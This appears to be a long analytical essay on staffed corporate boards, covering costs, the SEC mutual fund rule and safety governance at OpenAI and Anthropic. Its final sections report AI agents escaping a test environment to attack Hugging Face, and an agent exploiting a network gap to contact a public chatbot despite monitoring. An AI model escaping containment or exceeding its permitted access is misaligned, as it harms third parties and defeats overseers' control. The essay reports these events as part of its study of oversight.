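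The law on directors' confidential information is more permissive than the general rule suggests. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Happens When an Activist Goes on the Board?* (2018) notes that Delaware directors have a duty of confidentiality, but that a respected judge has argued in print that a fund's nominee may share confidential information with the fund. The judge was Laster, who made the argument in an article he co-wrote the year after he decided Trados.

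### The case for relational investors

Gilson and Gordon would avoid some of these problems by choosing a more patient nominator. In their alternative version of Board 3.0, a private equity firm would act as relational investor. It has less need to hurry than a hedge fund because its investors have committed their money for ten years, far longer than a hedge fund's investors do. When its right to elect directors runs out, either side can end the arrangement or both can renew it.

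*Shareholder Collaboration*, an article in the Texas Law Review, argues that managers and investors in knowledge-intensive businesses each know things the other needs, and that venture capital funds take board seats partly to combine what they know, a further reason that has little to do with distrust of managers. If that is right, a board without investors loses information as well as discipline.

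Gilson and Gordon think most institutions are unsuited to this kind of investing because they spread their money widely and compete on low fees. They name only one contemporary firm, ValueAct Capital, that has built a reputation for it. Rock described how the investment firm Trian bought a $1.05 billion stake in the bank BNY Mellon in 2014 and put one of its partners on the board. When another hedge fund later demanded the chief executive's dismissal, Trian defended him, and the bank's other big shareholders believed Trian because its own money was at stake. But Rock said that few investors are like Trian and few companies offer such an investor enough profit.

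Gabrielle Sulzberger, who sits on both public and private equity boards, raised a more basic objection at the conference. She said a private equity director has to plan the firm's exit from the start, and if she is still on the board after three or four years, something has probably gone wrong. Public company directors typically serve at least five years and consider a wider group of people. Her point weakens Gilson and Gordon's argument about patience, because a fund that lasts ten years does not hold each company for ten years. Four years is still much longer than the typical activist holds a stake, though it may be too short for a drug company or a mine.

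*Shareholder Collaboration* acknowledges that investors and managers could also collude against everyone else. An investor might protect a weak chief executive in return for a profitable side deal. Rock reported that he, Brav and Dorothy Lund looked for such cases among investors like Trian and found none. He explained that companies must disclose these deals, that disclosure would ruin the investor's credibility, and that these investors do not own enough to shield managers from a challenge. Gilson and Gordon's stronger version, in which the private equity firm elects a majority of the directors, would remove the protection that comes from limited ownership.

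### Changing the nominator or the rules

Letting an index fund nominate directors is one way to avoid a nominator with narrow interests, because the fund owns shares across the whole market. It rarely sells, so it has no exit to plan. It also has some reason to care about harm to others, since a company that earns $1 billion by costing its suppliers and customers $2 billion makes the fund poorer if the fund owns shares in them too. It has a weaker interest in competition, because it may own shares in every company in the industry.

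An index fund manager's greatest weakness in choosing directors is that it has almost nothing to gain from choosing well. Suppose an index fund holds 6% of a company worth $100 billion and charges its investors 0.05% a year. If its nominee raises the company's value by 1%, the fund's investors gain $60 million, but the manager earns only $30,000 a year more in fees. That would not pay for a serious search for one director, let alone analysts to support her. Several institutions could share the cost, but they would then have to agree on a candidate.

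Another approach is to restrict what directors may pass on. Only 19% of the settlements that Coffee and colleagues studied expressly did so, and many of those clauses still let the director share information with the activist. Coffee and Joshua Mitts propose in the CLS Blue Sky Blog that a director should share information with her sponsor only if she has good reason to believe that adequate confidentiality terms are in place. In a comment on the post, Douglas Chia suggested requiring the consent of every other director and a signed agreement with the company.

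A complete ban would defeat the purpose of a relational investor, whose analysts can't help the director without seeing what she sees. A more sensible rule would let named analysts see the information and bar the firm from trading while they have it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Determinants and Consequences of Appointing Activist Directors* (2023) lists trading restrictions among the drawbacks of a board seat, so investors already face some limits of this kind. A private equity firm that plans to hold for four years would mind a trading ban much less than a hedge fund would. However, private equity firms often own several companies in one industry, and a trading ban wouldn't stop a director's knowledge from helping a rival that her firm also owns. Rules about information also wouldn't change what she thinks the company should do.

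The most radical option is to let people with no financial stake choose the directors, as with the trust that elects directors of the AI developer Anthropic. Trustees who own no shares can't profit from a quick sale or inside information, and they can consider the interests of people who will never be shareholders. But trustees who choose a poor director lose only some reputation, whereas an investor loses money and so has a reason to notice and replace her. Trustees may also need years to find out that they chose badly, particularly if they rely on the company's managers for information.

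Someone else must therefore be able to correct the trustees, but each option brings back an earlier problem. If shareholders can remove the trustees, the trustees have a reason to please shareholders. If managers choose the trustees or control their budget, managers again choose the directors indirectly. If the trustees appoint their own successors, nobody inside the arrangement can correct them. American charities have long worked this way, though the state attorney general can sue trustees who misuse their position. Attorneys general have many charities to watch and mostly pursue theft and self-dealing, so they are unlikely to act against honest trustees who choose weak directors.

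## What a staffed board costs and what it would have to return

Many of the safeguards against capture and against the board becoming a second management cost money. The board needs a second analyst so that one can stay away from draft plans, and it has to pay more for people who are barred from joining management for five years afterwards. Critics object that a staffed board would cost shareholders more than it returned, even if the safeguards worked.

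Reformers accept that a staffed board would be expensive. Gilson and Gordon write that asking directors for much more time "will necessarily lead to much higher director compensation". There are also drawbacks less visible than pay and salaries. Managers spend time answering questions, some decisions take longer, and directors who know more may be easier to sue.

### The bill

Suppose a company adds five full-time directors and twelve staff to its board, at $1 million each per year including benefits and office space, for a total of $17 million. These figures are invented, and $1 million may be too little to attract a director from a private equity firm. The total would be about 11% of profit at a company that earns $160 million a year, which few shareholders would accept, but about 0.1% at one that earns $16 billion. The larger company might need more analysts, but not a hundred times as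 many, so the cost objection is much stronger at small companies.

The company also has to pay to recruit the directors. The SEC's *Investment Company Governance* (2005), which estimated what stronger boards would cost mutual funds, assumed that recruiting a director costs as much as a year of the director's pay and that a director serves about five years. On those assumptions, recruiting the five full-time directors adds another $1 million a year.

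Managers' time is harder to price. If the board's questions keep the equivalent of twelve employees busy, at $250,000 each, that adds $3 million a year. A delay can cost more. Suppose the analysts ask for another review of a product that would earn $60 million a year, and it launches a month late. The company loses $5 million if customers buy from a rival in the meantime, and far less if they wait. One $5 million delay a year brings the total to $26 million. This excludes any loss of initiative among managers, which nobody can price.

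Staff could raise or lower directors' legal exposure. In Delaware, shareholders with a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing can inspect a company's records, and lawsuits over failed oversight often depend on whether the directors knew about a problem and ignored it. A memo in which the board's own analyst warned of the problem two years earlier would help the shareholders' case. Directors might respond to that risk by acting on such warnings, or by asking the analyst to give them by phone instead of in writing.

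The SEC expected its rule to lower the price of directors' liability insurance for mutual funds, if it changed the price at all. It reasoned that insurers set the price mainly by the risk of misconduct, the assets under management and the maximum payout, with little regard to the number of directors, and that better oversight should reduce misconduct. The SEC made this forecast while defending its own rule.

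### The break-even rule

Lipton and Lorsch (1992), in *A Modest Proposal for Improved Corporate Governance*, did not claim that good governance produces good results. Lipton, a takeover lawyer, and Lorsch, a professor at Harvard Business School, observed that entrepreneurs who disdain it run some of the most successful companies. They called governance a safety valve for companies with poor managers or a failed strategy. If they are right, a staffed board resembles an insurance policy, except that it is supposed to prevent the loss instead of paying for it. It is worth buying if

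fall in the yearly chance of a disaster × loss from the disaster > yearly cost.

To cover its $17 million budget, the board has to cut the yearly chance of a possible $2 billion loss by 0.85 percentage points, which amounts to preventing one such loss about every 118 years. If the loss would be $100 billion, a cut of 0.017 points is enough, or one loss prevented about every 5,900 years.

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion on trades that were supposed to reduce its risk, an episode known as the "London Whale". Gilson and Gordon use it as an example of failed oversight at a bank that had come through the financial crisis better than many others. Under the rule, a board costing $17 million a year would have to prevent one loss of that size every 365 years to break even. It is hard to call that too expensive for a bank with nearly $100 billion in yearly revenue.

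The most a staffed board can save is lower at smaller companies, because they have less to lose. If a company has a 0.5% chance each year of losing $2 billion, a board that removed the risk completely would save it only $10 million a year on average.

Real boards miss things, so the risk has to be larger still. In the earlier example of capture, a part-time board deals with 10% of serious problems and a staffed board with 30%, or 15% if its directors become too attached to their jobs. If the same fraction of the remaining problems turn into disasters in each case, the staffed board prevents 22% of the disasters that would have happened under the part-time board, and the captured one prevents about 6%. The table shows how likely a disaster has to be under the part-time board for the $17 million to pay for itself.

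| Loss from the disaster | Fall needed in the yearly chance | Yearly chance needed beforehand, staffed board | Yearly chance needed beforehand, captured staffed board |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.85 points | 3.8% | 15.3% |
| $6.2 billion | 0.27 points | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| $100 billion | 0.017 points | 0.08% | 0.31% |

Capture makes a staffed board four times harder to justify, and using the fuller cost estimate of $26 million raises every figure by half. A company that earns $160 million a year might be worth $2.4 billion, so a $2 billion loss would wipe out most of its value. To justify even the lower cost estimate, the company would have to face such a loss about once every 26 years, and most companies of that size probably don't.

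But a board's staff could also cover its cost in ordinary years. If managers are about to pay 10% too much for a $2 billion acquisition, analysts who stop them save $200 million, and doing so once every eleven years would cover the $17 million a year. Savings on executive pay would help less. *Home Alone*, the study of boards on which the chief executive was the only insider, estimated that these chief executives were overpaid by $4.7 million a year, and a board that eliminated all of the excess would recover little more than a quarter of its cost. Lipton and Lorsch cite Donald Perkins, a former chairman of the retailer Jewel Companies, who thought that better governance would probably contribute only modestly to profits compared with outside forces.

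### Losses that shareholders don't bear

The rule's answer depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a company worth $10 billion could cause $100 billion of harm, most of it to people who own none of its shares. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose at most their $10 billion. For them, a $17 million board is worthwhile only if it reduces the yearly chance of that harm by at least 0.17 percentage points. When everyone's losses are counted, a reduction of 0.017 points is enough. A board that reduces the chance by 0.05 points would therefore be worth its cost to the public but not to the shareholders.

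Gilson and Gordon partly recognise this, naming finance as a natural place for their directors because a failure there hurts the wider economy as well as shareholders. But their model is voluntary, and most of the people who decide whether to pay for it would not bear the wider loss.

The rule also counts only the net fall in risk. Even if the analysts lower the chance of a disaster, a chief executive who stops confiding in the board may raise it, and so may part-time directors who relax because they assume somebody else has checked.

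Even a sympathetic board would struggle to estimate how much a staff reduces the chance of a disaster. In the break-even case for a $2 billion loss, the yearly chance falls from 3.8% to 3.0%. To confirm that fall by the usual standards of statistical evidence, researchers would need about 7,100 years of company records with a staff and as many without. If a hundred companies adopted staffed boards, they would take 71 years to produce the records with a staff. For the $100 billion disaster, researchers would need about 370,000 company-years on each side.

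The studies that critics and reformers cite relate pay, profits or share prices to how many committees directors sit on, when directors joined, or how many executives are on the board. None of them measures the return on board staff. Researchers would learn more, and sooner, from less dramatic outcomes, such as whether the board or a regulator first discovered a problem. Until they study these, any figure for how much board staff reduce risk is a guess.

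### The American fund rule of 2004

The SEC had to estimate the cost of board staff when it tried to strengthen the boards of mutual funds. A mutual fund pools its investors' money, and a separate company, the adviser, usually runs it for a fee. The fund's board approves the adviser's contract and is meant to protect investors, because the adviser's profits come out of their savings. In 2003 investigators found that several advisers had let favoured clients trade fund shares at other investors' expense, sometimes after the day's price had been fixed.

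The law bans certain transactions between funds and their advisers, but ten SEC rules exempt funds from these bans if they meet certain conditions. The SEC estimated that about 90% of funds used at least one exemption, so any conditions it added to all ten rules would apply to nearly every fund. In 2004 it added or tightened five conditions. At least 75% of a fund's directors had to be independent of the adviser, and so did the chair. The board had to assess its own work once a year, and the independent directors had to meet alone every quarter. The fund also had to authorise its independent directors to hire employees and outside experts.

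The SEC wanted this last condition because fund directors oversee complicated transactions that may be beyond their expertise. Directors did not have to hire anyone. Boards typically already had the power to hire under state law, so the SEC's staff knew of no cost that the condition would add. The condition passed unanimously, while the 75% requirement and the independent chair passed by three votes to two.

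The two dissenting commissioners, Cynthia Glassman and Paul Atkins, thought the majority was ignoring a cost that investors would eventually pay. They argued that an independent chair who wanted to do the job well would probably need a staff, so the SEC could not treat staff as free merely because no rule required them. They called the majority's argument "tortured logic and circular reasoning". They also raised the objection about capture, since they expected both the chair and the staff to depend on the adviser and lose their independent perspective.

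The SEC's advice to investors includes an example of why small costs matter. If $10,000 earns 10% a year before costs for 20 years, an investor who pays 0.5% a year in costs ends up with $60,858, and one who pays 1.5% ends up with $49,725.

The Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, sued over the 75% requirement and the independent chair, but not over the authority to hire staff. In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2005), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that the SEC had the power to impose both conditions and had given adequate reasons for them. But the SEC had said that it had no reliable basis for estimating what a chair's staff would cost. The judges held that even if the SEC could not tell how many chairs would hire staff, it "readily could have estimated the cost to an individual fund", and they sent the rule back.

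The SEC replied eight days later, just before its chairman left office, and kept both conditions over the same two dissents. This time it gave figures, assuming that a chair would hire at most one senior business analyst and one executive assistant. It used salary surveys to estimate their pay in New York at $136,671 and $73,088, then added 50% for benefits and overheads.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
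| Senior business analyst | $205,007 |
| Executive assistant | $109,632 |
| Both, for one board | $314,639 |
| Both, per fund, if a board oversees 7.4 funds | $42,519 |
| Staff, extra legal advice and higher pay for the chair, per fund | $47,220 |

The average fund had $912 million in assets, so the last figure comes to about 52 cents a year for someone with $10,000 invested. The SEC called such costs minimal and said the conditions would be justified even if they cost several times more.

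For the average fund, this is convincing. The dissenters' example concerns a difference in costs of one percentage point, which is nearly 200 times larger. But staff would cost small funds much more relative to their assets. The same two people would have cost a group with $50 million in total, the SEC's upper limit for a small group, 0.63% of its assets every year, or $63 on a $10,000 investment. The SEC replied that small groups would rarely hire anyone. Its figures for directors' pay also show that small groups can pay more per fund. The typical director of a board with 70 or more funds earned $111,500, or at most $1,593 per fund, while one on a small board earned $12,500, which a single fund might have to pay alone.

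The SEC's list of costs was also short. It left out the time the adviser's employees would spend answering the analyst, unless the SEC counted that time among the "ancillary costs" it expected to be minor.

The SEC thought the benefits were substantial but conceded that they were "not easily quantifiable in terms of dollars". In one respect they should be easier to measure at a fund than at an ordinary company, because a fund's board negotiates the adviser's fee every year. If a chair with an analyst persuaded the adviser to cut its fee by just over 0.005% of assets, the average fund would recover the whole $47,220.

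Instead, the two sides argued over a study of fund chairs, which did not examine staff. The study, commissioned by the fund company Fidelity, found better performance at funds whose chairs came from management. Its results on expenses depended on how they were measured, and the researchers cautioned that other differences between the funds might explain the gap in performance. John Bogle, the founder of Fidelity's rival Vanguard, concluded from the same data that funds with independent chairs did slightly better and cost less. The SEC's chairman told the meeting that adopted the rule that "there are no empirical studies that are worth much". The court noted this remark but still held that the SEC could rely on experience and judgement without commissioning its own study.

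The SEC eventually lost in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2006), where the D.C. Circuit held that it should have let the public comment on the pay and salary surveys behind its new figures. Instead of striking the conditions down at once, the court gave the SEC 90 days to collect comments because many funds had already complied, according to JURIST's *Federal court orders SEC to get public input on mutual funds rules* (2006). PLANSPONSOR's *Business Groups Win Second Fund Director Independence Rule Challenge* (2006) reports that the decision effectively threw out the requirement for independent directors and only delayed its effect.

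In the first decision, the judges objected that the SEC had not estimated what board staff would cost, and in the second, that it had done so in private. Neither decision found that the cost was too high. The judges required the SEC to estimate the cost but let it rely on its judgement about the benefits. A critic of staffed boards could fairly call that lenient, but a regulator with no staffed boards to study could hardly have met a stricter test.

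### An optional expense

Gilson and Gordon's main reply to the cost objection is that their model is optional and meant for cases where close monitoring of strategy would be "particularly valuable". They also think it could help some companies avoid more drastic ways of escaping stock market pressure, such as selling themselves to a private equity firm or giving the founders extra votes. A company that avoided a buyout this way could count the fees it saved as part of the return.

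The history of the fund rule partly supports them. All five commissioners voted to let directors hire staff, and the Chamber did not challenge that condition. The dispute was over requirements. A company pays nothing for an option it declines, so the company earning $160 million can ignore Board 3.0 and keep its 11%.

But the existing board would make the choice, and in practice the chief executive would have a say. Executives with something to hide are the least likely to let in twelve analysts, and they can cite the expense as a respectable reason for refusing. Those who do adopt the model may mainly want protection from activist hedge funds. The companies that adopt staffed boards would therefore not reliably be the ones that need them.

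Staffed boards may not stay optional, either. The independent board spread partly because chief executives found it useful against takeovers, and the stock exchanges later required a majority of independent directors. If a few large banks adopted staffed boards, investors might soon ask why a mid-sized manufacturer had not.

In 1992 Lipton and Lorsch proposed a cheaper route, in which boards would change their own habits without new laws, stock exchange rules or court decisions. In their experience, the most common complaint among directors was lack of time. Boards met fewer than eight times a year, and directors rarely spent a full working day together around each meeting. Independent directors were troubled most by the volume and complexity of the information they received, and few complained of having too little.

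If ten part-time directors each worked five more days a year at $10,000 a day, the company would pay $500,000. The directors would have more time to deliberate together, which Shapira and colleagues think boards lack most, but they would still depend on managers for nearly everything they read. The SEC's analyst and assistant would reduce that dependence, and after two decades of inflation they might also cost about $500,000.

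The extra days and the two employees come to $1 million a year, the cost of one of the twelve staff in the larger budget. To cover that cost, they would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $2 billion loss by 0.05 percentage points, instead of the 0.85 required for the larger budget. A single analyst will miss much that a team of twelve would find. But a board could try the small version for a year or two, see whether the directors read what the analyst writes, and then decide whether to hire the other eleven.

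## Who on the board oversees safety at AI developers

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, could both cause losses that fall mostly on people other than their shareholders. Each has given power over its board to people who are supposed to put the public ahead of the share price. At OpenAI they belong to a nonprofit that controls the company, and at Anthropic they are the trustees of a trust.

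### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and by 2023 its nonprofit board controlled a for-profit business worth more than $80 billion. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capital funds and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Five days after his dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

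Helen Toner, one of those directors, described the complaint on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly judge how well those processes worked.

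The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and reported in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, had led to it. According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors had also acted without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed Toner's complaints. Her account and the firm's conflict less than they seem to, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he tells them about safety.

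### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). It keeps control through a special class of shares that lets its board appoint and remove all the company's directors. The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that the state would not object to the restructuring.

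On questions of safety and security, the memorandum requires the company's directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests, so for them the break-even rule includes everyone's losses. But OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions it treats as questions of safety and security.

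The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over what the company does about safety. It can demand changes and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's risk thresholds. This matters because the company writes those thresholds. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, says in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

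However, the committee usually reviews a model only after management has decided to release it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee reviews that decision using evidence that the company's employees have assembled.

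The committee has used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He also said that its requests for more data had held up other releases and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed the restructuring, finds this encouraging but notes that outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed or why. Kolter was describing his own committee, but he gave a specific number under oath, which is better evidence than a company's assurances.

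Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever its directors regularly receive, along with anything else they are given about AI safety. If managers do not tell the company's board about something, he will not learn of it this way and has to know what to ask for.

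In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

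The Delaware Department of Justice required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). For most of that year, Kolter was the only such director. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He joined the committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*).

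In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He subjectively estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. Companies seldom recruit directors who make such statements publicly when they join. He had also been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, which suggests that the two companies consider few people qualified for this work.

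The Foundation's other directors sit on both boards. They have to consider the mission on the Foundation's board and, except on safety questions, investors as well on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum requires them to take yearly training on their duties to each board. The company's chief compliance officer provides this training with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps teach directors to stay independent of the company. Not For Private Gain adds that two directors who joined both boards after the restructuring, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

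### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from early on and added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the company wanted to commit itself to safety while earning profits for investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The trustees chose one of five directors at the end of 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and could choose four of seven by the time Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026.

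The founders in effect control the other three seats. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, a company owned by seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose, so public shareholders can't outvote it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven can decide how to cast those votes.

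The trust can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is also a director, only through the board. If all seven directors vote and the three whom the founders elect support him, all four of the trust's directors must vote to dismiss him. The trustees could replace one who refused, but they would need enough confidence in their own judgement to overrule someone they had chosen, who knows the company better than they do.

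| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The Foundation's board | The trust chooses four, the founders in effect three |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The company's board | The company's board |
| Who first decides whether to release a model | The chief executive or his delegate | No explicit rule in the prospectus sends the decision to the board, according to a law professor who discussed it |
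| Who outside management can halt a release | The Safety and Security Committee | The board, through its general power over the company |

Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on releases. Anthropic's directors could still stop a release, because a Delaware board may direct the business as it sees fit. But they would first have to find out about the release in time and put it on their agenda, whereas OpenAI's committee has a standing right of approval. Anthropic's directors must also balance stockholders' financial interests, the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects, while OpenAI's must disregard stockholders' financial interests when they decide about safety.

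Stockholders can override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in some circumstances. The 2023 design let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 critique, raised the possibility that anyone who read the full agreement would immediately see that the trust had no real power. Anthropic's later prospectus gave employees other than the founders a separate class of stock that votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

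If he is right, outside investors alone can't override the trust. But Anthropic's employees get a formal vote, and OpenAI's board took Altman back largely because its employees forced it to. Anthropic's employees could protect the trust from founders who had lost interest in safety, but they could also help the founders remove trustees who had delayed a profitable model, especially if much of their own wealth is in the company's shares.

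Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, though he thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Frazier called the choice of five such people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which may have preserved the mission or made the trust less independent.

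Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). One member is Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom the trust appointed to the board. Anthropic emphasised that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. That experience is relevant because drug companies must prove that a product is safe before they can sell it, but he already has one of the most demanding jobs in business. The other member is Chris Liddell, a former White House official who was previously Microsoft's finance chief.

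The rule that trustees have no financial interest doesn't apply to the directors they elect. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists a proposed purchase of $3 million of shares by Liddell among insiders' holdings. A charitable fund set up by Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million. Directors of most companies own shares, which investors like because it gives directors a reason to care about the company's value. On a safety committee, the same shares give directors a financial reason not to order a delay.

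Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a controlled company and exempt it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to appoint Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair and the chief executive's sister, to that committee. An arrangement meant to limit managers' influence has therefore given a manager a role in choosing directors, although the trust still elects the majority.

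### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have nothing comparable. At Alphabet, which owns Google, and at Meta, existing board committees, above all the audit committee, oversee AI mainly as one risk among others. Founders hold most of the votes at both companies, so other shareholders can ask for a separate safety committee but can't force the board to create one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta for years resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle such concerns. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026 in a way that concentrated power with its chief executive, Elon Musk.

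### Staff, budgets and outside experts

OpenAI's overseers have a strong claim on the company's resources. Under the memorandum, the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the employees, research, models and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. But employees on loan from the company would still depend on its managers for their careers, as the assistants of Japan's corporate auditors do.

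The memorandum does not give the Safety and Security Committee any staff, a budget or the right to hire outside experts. A September 2024 resolution defines the committee's authority and may cover these points, but OpenAI has not released it. The memorandum does let the attorney general hire experts to review a proposed change of control or another major change to the structure, and charge the reasonable cost to the Foundation.

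In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants and run its operations. The Foundation had not yet appointed a chief executive, and all the committee's members were part-time. Not For Private Gain is a critic of OpenAI, and a small staff could exist without any announcement, but OpenAI could easily have corrected the record by naming a staff member. The Foundation could afford the small version of a staffed board, which would cost about $1 million a year. That is 0.0005% of its stake in the company, which was worth close to $200 billion, though most of the stake is not cash.

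Anthropic has published less about this. Its account of the trust describes the trustees' expertise and independence, and The Standard's report on the prospectus names the two members of the safety committee, but neither mentions staff, a budget or a right to outside advice for them. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that a draft of the prospectus gave no figure for spending on safety. Anthropic had said separately that about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. Managers control that computing power, and the figure doesn't show what the directors can find out for themselves.

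Now that Anthropic is listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives its audit committee the authority to hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and makes the company pay for them. The Act does not mention safety committees, so whether Narasimhan and Liddell can hire an expert to check a model at Anthropic's expense depends on what the board allows.

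## How each objection fares at a fast-moving AI developer

If Anthropic's board let its safety committee hire an expert, the expert would have to work quickly. Anthropic released models on 1, 22 and 28 September 2026. By Shapira and colleagues' figures, the average S&P 500 board meets about every 47 days, so all three releases could have fallen between two ordinary meetings. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, early in the same month and added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna a few weeks later. A spokesperson said more models would follow soon.

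If two analysts need four weeks to check the evidence on one model, a board would need six analysts to keep up with Anthropic's September releases. The cheapest staffed board, with one analyst, would take eight weeks per model, and at September's pace the company would release five or six more in that time. September may have been unusually busy, and a minor update needs less checking than a new flagship.

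Directors also have a lot to read. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) mentions a 186-page report in which Anthropic set out its safeguards in August. A director reading at the 18 to 24 seconds a page that Board Intelligence found would finish it in about an hour and would probably not understand much of it.

### Stopping a release is an operating decision

Critics who fear that a staffed board will act as a second management can easily point to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a launch, because choosing when to sell a product is a highly operational decision. But OpenAI made several kinds of stopping decisions in 2026, and a committee could take part in only some of them.

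The quickest decisions take minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, describes a system that monitors OpenAI's models during training and testing. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

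This went wrong within five weeks, when an agent in a training run on 20 September found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected it to, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. No committee could have helped in that time, however many hours its members worked.

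| Decision | Time available | Who decides, on OpenAI's public account |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a run that has set off an alarm | 30 minutes | Safety, security and research teams |
| Pause training of the most capable models | Days | "We", with no mention of the committee |
| Restart a large run | Weeks | "We", with no mention of the committee |
| Release a finished model | Days or weeks | The chief executive or his delegate, with the committee able to halt it |

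Managers seem to have made all of OpenAI's major decisions to halt work in 2026. In August the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and then shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

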